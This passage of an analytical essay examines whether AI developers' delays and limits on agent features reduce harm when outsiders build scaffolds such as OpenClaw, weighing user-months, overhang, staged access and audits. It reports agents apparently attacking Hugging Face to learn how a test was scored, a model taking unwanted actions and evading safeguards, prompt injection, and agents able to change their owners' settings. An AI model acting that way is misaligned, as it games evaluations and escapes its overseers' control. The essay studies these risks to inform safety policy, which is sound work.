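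Browser Use's launch announcement didn't mention safeguards of this kind, though a sales pitch doesn't list everything a product does. It did advertise features that make an agent harder for websites to stop, such as changing its internet address and staying logged in. These features weaken one of the few outside limits on an agent.

How many people each version reaches is harder to compare. TechRadar's *I used the OpenAI Operator rival Browser Use and it's impressive* describes the free version as a toolkit for developers, because users have to know how the tools work. ChatGPT Agent didn't require that knowledge, and at its peak, around its launch, four million paying subscribers used it each week, according to The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI’s Year of Agents?* But OpenAI had hoped for 10% of all ChatGPT users, and four million was about 0.6% of the 680 million it had at the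 time. Within a few months, weekly use of the agent fell below one million subscribers.

An outside agent can have as many users as a developer's. Steinberger has claimed a few million monthly users for OpenClaw. That figure is doubtful, but if correct, it would mean OpenClaw had more users than ChatGPT Agent did after its decline. Developers' agents have grown since. The Next Web (2026) reported that Codex had roughly 8 million weekly users by mid-July 2026, according to OpenAI.

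Only the developer can turn a feature on for people who haven't asked for it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News that ChatGPT Agent was off until a user selected it. If OpenAI leaves a feature off by default, outsiders such as OpenClaw's maintainers can't turn it on for everyone who uses ChatGPT.

### How much use a delay avoids

A hypothetical example shows how much these differences in reach could matter. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose 5% of them, or 60 million people, would use a new feature, but OpenAI holds it back for eight months while a million people use an outside version.

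Use avoided: 1.2 billion × 5% × 8 months = 480 million user-months

Use that remains: 1 million × 8 months = 8 million user-months

If each month of use carries the same risk in both versions, the delay prevents almost all the harm. It also prevents whatever good the feature would have done over 480 million months of use, so it makes sense only if the harm would outweigh that good.

The outside version may be riskier, however, and some people may use it only because OpenAI has nothing to offer them. Let U be the user-months avoided and e the extra user-months that the delay sends to the outside version. If a month of use does harm h_d with the developer's version and h_o with the outside one, the delay reduces total harm as long as

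h_o / h_d < U / e

The table shows the worst case for restraint, in which the delay accounts for all one million outside users. The lower two rows replace the invented 5% with the actual share of ChatGPT users who used ChatGPT Agent.

| Share who would use the feature | User-months avoided | The delay backfires if the outside version is riskier by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (invented) | 480 million | 60 |
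| About 0.6% (ChatGPT Agent at its peak) | 56 million | 7 |
| About 0.15% (the most it had a few months later) | 14 million | 1.8 |

If confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by 90%, an outside version that never asks for confirmation but is otherwise the same is ten times as risky. In the first row, the delay would still be well worth it. In the second, it would increase the total risk only if more than about 70% of the outside users had turned to outside versions because of it. The futility argument is therefore much weaker for features that a large share of ChatGPT's users would take up than for ones that interest only a few enthusiasts.

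Nobody has measured how many people go elsewhere when a developer holds something back. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's limits on OpenClaw in 2026, which it imposed because of cost, not safety. Thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), published a week before the April block, explained how users who had already lost access could move their agents to open models, either through a hosting service or on their own computers.

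Those users already had a working agent and months of its notes, so they had good reason to keep it running. Someone who has never had an agent has less reason to look for one. Most people who tried ChatGPT Agent stopped using it within months, although it was built into an app they were paying for. A person familiar with the product told The Information that people didn't quite know what to do with it. Few of the people who tried it would have installed Browser Use if OpenAI had waited longer to release the agent.

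### When one reckless owner is enough

Counting user-months makes sense for harms that add up, such as wrong purchases and leaked emails. It doesn't help when a single deployment could do most of the damage, for example by releasing a computer worm that spreads by itself. The danger then depends on the most reckless person with access to the feature, who is probably already using the outside version.

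Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 people worldwide would run an unrestricted agent on some very dangerous task, and that each has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If 95 of them would use outside software whatever OpenAI did, a delay stops at most five people and lowers the chance only to 85%, even though the same delay could cut total use by 98%.

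Reckless owners also have reasons to avoid a developer's version. OpenAI's agent Operator refused 97% of the harmful tasks in one of the company's tests, and it interrupted its user with requests for approval. The people running ChaosGPT and MJ Rathbun chose to do without such requests.

Some dangerous tasks were easier with tools other than Operator's browser. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to create a Bitcoin wallet, a small step towards an agent that could support itself. Operator succeeded in only 10% of attempts because it kept misreading long strings of characters on the screen. Plain GPT-4o, which OpenAI seems to have tested with text commands instead of screenshots, succeeded in 86%. Holding back Operator would not have stopped an outsider from giving GPT-4o a shell.

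### Holding back the ability instead of the product

OpenAI trained a model to use a browser and built a product, Operator, around it. A developer can hold back either the model or the product. If OpenAI had sold the trained model through its API but never released Operator, outsiders could have built something similar within weeks. Without that training, they would have had only agents like Browser Use on GPT-4o, which failed at 70% of the tasks in Xue and colleagues' test.

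An ability that a developer holds back in training is much harder for outsiders to add than a feature left out of a product. They can't add it just by writing a scaffold. They can fine-tune an open model or wait for another company to release one that has the ability, which took about three months on average by Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. When a developer only leaves a feature out of a product, the model still has the underlying ability (an overhang), and anyone with access to the model can use it once they build the missing software.

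A developer can also finish training a model and keep it from outsiders. When OpenAI shelved its new model in September 2026, outsiders could not release a version of it because they had neither the weights nor API access. Withholding a model limits outsiders about as much as restraint in training does, but it protects less against accidents inside the company, since staff can still run the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were part of one of OpenAI's own tests, so no decision about products would have stopped them.

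OpenAI also kept a newer model for its own product when it moved Operator to a model based on o3 but left the API version on GPT-4o. This limited what outsiders could build, but it may have made their agents less safe. In tests based on attacks that human testers had found, the o3 version of Operator ignored 89% of irrelevant instructions on web pages, compared with 82% for the GPT-4o version. OpenAI had also trained the o3 version on extra examples of when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. An ordinary o3 model that an outsider connected to a browser would have lacked that training.

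Holding back training probably hurts a developer more than delaying or limiting a product. Reinforcement learning taught Operator to correct its errors and adapt to unexpected events, and those skills are useful for many kinds of work besides browsing. A developer that gave up such training would probably fall behind its rivals in all of that work. This may be why the documented cases of restraint from 2025 are delays and limits on products. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 came only after its agents had reached other organisations' systems.

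### Developers' help for outsiders

Developers also make outside agents easier to build. By November 2024, while still preparing Operator, OpenAI had published Swarm, an experimental open-source framework for making several agents work together (The Decoder). In Operator's system card, OpenAI said that it planned to offer the underlying model through its API, and that this would bring new kinds of attack because developers could let the model control entire computers instead of just a browser. Anthropic has published MCP and a development kit based on Claude Code.

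In February 2026 OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, who Altman said would "drive the next generation of personal agents", Fortune (2026) reported. Altman also said that OpenAI would continue to support OpenClaw as an open-source project. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent without memory because of prompt injection, yet it was now backing an agent that relied on memory and, like ChatGPT Agent, had no reliable defence against such attacks.

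One good reason for this support is that money or engineers from OpenAI could make OpenClaw safer than its volunteers could alone. But the support weakens the claim that outsiders would add a feature whatever the developer did. Outsiders might have taken months longer without the kits, the API and the funding, so a developer that provides all three is partly responsible for how soon the feature arrives.

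The kits also let a developer pass on some of its safeguards. OpenAI or Anthropic could publish one in which an agent has to ask before it spends money or deletes files, unless the builder turns the check off. A reckless builder would turn it off, but many others would probably leave it on, as people usually do with default settings.

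## Can safety by small steps work when outsiders choose some of the steps?

When a developer delays a feature or leaves one out of a product, it keeps the change in what its models can do small enough to learn from. Some people doubt that this strategy, called iterative safety, can work for very capable AI even if the developer controls every change. Outsiders add a further difficulty by making some of the changes themselves.

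### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI has defended the strategy at greater length than anyone else. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that a gradual transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do almost any mental work a person can) gives people and governments time to understand what is happening and write rules while the stakes are still fairly low.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, it could learn little from earlier systems, and the best it could do was practise by treating them with exaggerated caution. This is why it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. It holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because it learns how to make the next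 system safe by releasing the current one.

OpenAI allows for exceptions if a model's risks outweigh its benefits. The company might test such a model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools the model had helped develop. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* adds that safety research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down as systems get closer to being able to improve themselves.

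According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its own history and argued that its position subtly favours releasing a model unless there is conclusive evidence of immediate danger. That standard would nearly always favour release when outsiders build the agents, because a developer can't have conclusive evidence about software nobody has written yet.

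OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company used the strategy internally. Staff had limited, monitored access to a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published this account.

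OpenAI judged that the strategy worked, but it published the account on 20 July, the same day it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The two cases may have involved different models, but OpenAI controlled the model, the scaffold and the test, and still took a week to find out what its agents had done. The extra training in the repair OpenAI described stays with the model wherever it runs, but the monitor protects an outsider's agent only if OpenAI also applies it to API traffic.

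### The attempt that nobody can repeat

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that nobody can rehearse the step at which AI systems become strong enough to defeat the people who oversee them. People survive the failures of weaker systems and learn from them, but a failure after that step would kill the people observing it. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that a gradual transition doesn't help, because lessons from the weaker systems still have to hold for the stronger ones.

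*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* supports this argument with engineering failures. Viking 1, an American lander on Mars, could not be repaired by hand, so its engineers designed it to receive new software by radio in case they needed to correct mistakes. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not send a correction.

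Something similar could happen with an agent. An owner normally corrects an OpenClaw agent by changing its settings, but as Eykholt and colleagues pointed out, an agent that can act as its owner can change those settings too.

The essay's other space probe, the Mars Observer, shows the limits of testing. It probably exploded because fuel vapour had leaked into its pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, which no test on Earth could fully reproduce. A developer that tests a model for a few weeks in a clean scaffold likewise learns little about an agent that will work from months of somebody's notes.

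The continuous progress OpenAI expects could still be too fast to react to, according to MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives its author's views and not necessarily the institute's. Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend, which makes it predictable but not necessarily slow. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s. The response takes this to mean centuries of change in a few years. OpenAI wrote only that the transformation would start within a few years, though it didn't explain why it expects enough time to adjust.

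Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, thinks Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that people must get alignment (making an AI system pursue what its makers intend) right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about it from earlier experiments. Christiano expects to learn a lot from trial and error, according to a comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. The essay accepts that earlier experience helps. It compares the problem to starting a shoe company, where the founders can redesign the shoe many times but get only one attempt at the company.

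Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* suggests that if testers can recognise a misaligned system before it has the affordances to do serious damage, the developer can correct it and try again. This depends on withholding those affordances until the tests are finished and on testers knowing which ones matter. A model that seems too weak to be dangerous in the developer's scaffold may be dangerous in someone else's.

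Yudkowsky and Soares haven't proved their case. A review in Lawfare points out that their book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The accidents with outsiders' agents so far can't settle the question either, because none has come close to a decisive failure.

### Does building agents early prevent a sudden jump?

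In 2023 Christiano argued for publishing more about what language model agents can do, even if this attracted investment. One of his reasons was overhang. If companies spend billions on larger models but neglect agents, small improvements to agents could later produce a sudden jump in ability. Working on agents early uses up the easy improvements, so fewer are left when models are more dangerous.

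Suppose early work on agents brings AI progress forward by one day now but slows it by c days later, because the easy improvements are gone. If a day of preparation later is worth v times as much as a day now, the trade is worthwhile when

c × v > 1

Christiano guessed that c was about 0.5 and found anything from 0 to 0.9 plausible. He put v at about 2 for technical research, often more, and thought it was higher for policy. With c at 0.5 and v at 2, the trade breaks even. If c were only 0.2, a later day would have to be worth more than five days now for the trade to be worthwhile. He called the effect of overhang alone ambiguous, and said he would hesitate to speed up agents for the sake of safety.

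His other reason, which made him somewhat more favourable, was that the agents he had in mind divide a task into steps people can read, and a good scaffold gets the same work out of a weaker model. A critic replied that AutoGPT didn't work and that developers would instead train agents on whole tasks, which would move more of the planning inside the model, where people can't read it. DeepSeek's large-scale reinforcement learning fits that prediction. Christiano had answered that models trained this way would still write out readable steps and use tools made for people, and current agents largely do. But he also thought agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a system pursues a high score instead of doing the intended task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test was scored, make that look less likely.

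Others questioned whether extra time later would be so valuable. It may be wasted if nobody has a workable plan for when a dangerous ability appears. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 suggest that a developer can react strongly once its agents have caused harm, but they don't show that it will use the time well.

Another reply was that the answer depends on what people would have built anyway. Running something like ChaosGPT in a controlled setting is useful if somebody is about to run it on the open internet, but building a better version that nobody else would have tried is much harder to justify.

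### New tools for an old model, and a new model for old tools

Overhang looks different if we describe each deployment as a pair (M, a), where M is the model and a is its set of affordances. Changing either one is a step.

Suppose an owner starts with Model A in a plain chat program and adds one tool a month. In August a stronger Model B comes out, and the owner selects it in the agent's settings.

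| Month | Deployment | Tools new to the model |
|---|---|---|
| March | (A, none) | 0 |
| April | (A, calendar) | 1 |
| May | (A, calendar + email) | 1 |
| June | (A, calendar + email + shell) | 1 |
| July | (A, calendar + email + shell + wallet) | 1 |
| August | (B, calendar + email + shell + wallet) | 4 |

From April to July, the owner has a month with each new tool to see how Model A handles it. If something goes wrong in June, the owner would suspect the shell first. In August, Model B gets all four tools on its first day, along with notes that Model A wrote. Without the outsider's scaffold, the August step would have been from Model A with no tools to Model B with no tools. The scaffold lets the owner add affordances gradually, but it makes switching to a new model a larger step.

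Counting combinations of tools gives a similar result. Four tools can form 16 combinations, including the one with no tools. The monthly additions created 1, 2, 4 and 8 new combinations for Model A, while all 16 are new to Model B. A fifth tool for Model A would have created 16 more, so even one added tool can eventually be a large step. But all of those would include the fifth tool, so the owner could eliminate them by removing it and keep everything else. With Model B, the owner can only switch back to Model A or take away tools that had been working well.

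The August step is smaller than the table shows if Model B behaves much like Model A, because most of the owner's experience still applies. The owner in the table is also unusually patient. Someone who installs OpenClaw can connect a shell, a browser and an inbox in one afternoon. Agents' access to tools grows more gradually across all owners together. Payment tools spread over more than a year, but thousands of owners can select a new model on the day it comes out.

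A new model can also get access to tools already in its developer's own products, but the developer can turn some of them off for the launch, as OpenAI did with memory in ChatGPT Agent. The developer can't turn off a wallet that someone has connected to their OpenClaw agent.

Outsiders' scaffolds complicate the case for building agents early. They put more of the current model's abilities to use, which reduces its overhang. But they also leave many connected tools in place for the next model, so each new model can immediately use its extra abilities on people's accounts.

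### Rehearsing the change of model

A developer can make the August step less of a surprise by trying it before release. DeepSeek did part of this when it tested V4.1-Flash in other people's scaffolds, though it measured only the model's ability.

Testing a new model in a fresh installation of OpenClaw would leave out much of what the model inherits in real use. To include it, a tester could let Model A run an agent for several weeks with invented contacts and a wallet of test money, then replace it with Model B. The tester would check whether Model B respects limits recorded in the old notes and see what it does with half-finished tasks. The tester could copy the workspace's files to repeat the test many times.

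If 300 independent runs produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. But if a million owners each ran one session on release day, a 1% failure rate would still mean 10,000 failures.

### Staged access

Staged access limits how many people experience a failure that the tests missed. If the provider first admits 1,000 owners who run one session each, and 1% of sessions fail, about ten sessions will fail, and the chance of no failures is less than 1 in 20,000. The provider can then correct the problem before admitting anyone else, if the owners notice the failures and report them.

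OpenAI already stages access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber skills. A provider could also stage access to tools, for example by limiting a new model to read-only tools for the first month and allowing tools that act later. The provider could enforce much of this because it can see the tool definitions in each request. Enforcement would be difficult when a tool can both read and act, as a shell can, or when its description is dishonest.

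A provider staging a release will be tempted to start with careful companies it trusts, but their agents may run in sandboxes with a person approving every payment. A trial limited to them would reveal little about how the model behaves in a hobbyist's scaffold. Customers who have to wait may also move to a rival that releases its models to everyone at once. And staging can't help with a failure that is a disaster the first time it happens, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

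### Who would submit a change to an audit?

Sharkey and colleagues propose that the audit before each change in a system's affordances include risk assessments, scenario planning and tests. They count new tools, wider distribution and changes to guardrails as such changes, and would require more auditing as either a system's abilities or its affordances increase. Apollo Research adds that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them.

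The proposal suits developers, because they plan changes and can wait for an answer. Outsiders who build an agent may have no plan to submit. OpenClaw's maintainers choose the default heartbeat, a stranger writes the email server, a provider supplies the model, and the owner connects them in an evening.

The owner is the only person who knows the whole combination, but few owners would wait weeks for permission to connect a calendar. Auditors couldn't keep up with the new tools. The number of public MCP tools grew by about 13,000 a month between January 2025 and February 2026, so a body that reviewed 100 a month would have covered less than 1% of the new ones, even without checking any combinations.

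Framework maintainers are more promising because one change to a default affects everyone who leaves the settings alone. OpenClaw's maintainers could submit for audit only the changes that widen default permissions, let agents run longer unattended, or alter how memory works. Most code changes would not need an audit. But the foundation would have to accept delays, and since the code is free, someone who disliked the audit could publish an unaudited copy.

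Providers could encourage maintainers to take part, for instance by giving audited scaffolds earlier access to new models. They could also refuse service to some unaudited ones. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that a provider could detect and filter out the prompts a prohibited scaffold uses, though its owners can rewrite them. Providers sell competing agents, so after Anthropic's dispute with OpenClaw, outsiders would have good reason to want an independent auditor.

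Employers can already do something like this on a small scale. An administrator deciding whether to approve a connector for all employees considers a change in affordances before it happens. This is easier than auditing the public because the employer controls the change and suffers much of the harm if it goes wrong.

A scaffold can behave differently with another model, so auditors would have to repeat at least their most important tests whenever a major model came out. Otherwise an old approval could create the false confidence that Apollo Research warns about.

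### Taking a step back

With a closed model, the provider can reverse the August step for all its customers, as OpenAI did when it restored the earlier version of GPT-4o. But restoring Model A doesn't undo the emails and crypto payments Model B sent, and Model B may have edited the instruction files that Model A will now read. To return to July's agent, an owner needs a copy of the workspace from before the change. The full backups that OpenClaw added in October 2026 should make this easier.

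A developer that publishes a model's weights can't reverse the step. It also can't know how large the step will be, because people may keep building better scaffolds and fine-tunes for the model for years. OpenAI recommends considering how a malicious person could modify a model before sharing its weights. Sharkey and colleagues go further and want developers to demonstrate that a model is safe before publishing it. They also want someone to track and secure every copy of the most capable models, which rules out open release for those models.

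One advantage of open weights is that a cautious owner can keep Model A for as long as they like, whereas a provider that retires Model A forces its customers to change models. Providers could offer some of the same protection by keeping Model A available for several months after releasing Model B. Owners could then try Model B with only the calendar connected, and keep the wallet connected to Model A.
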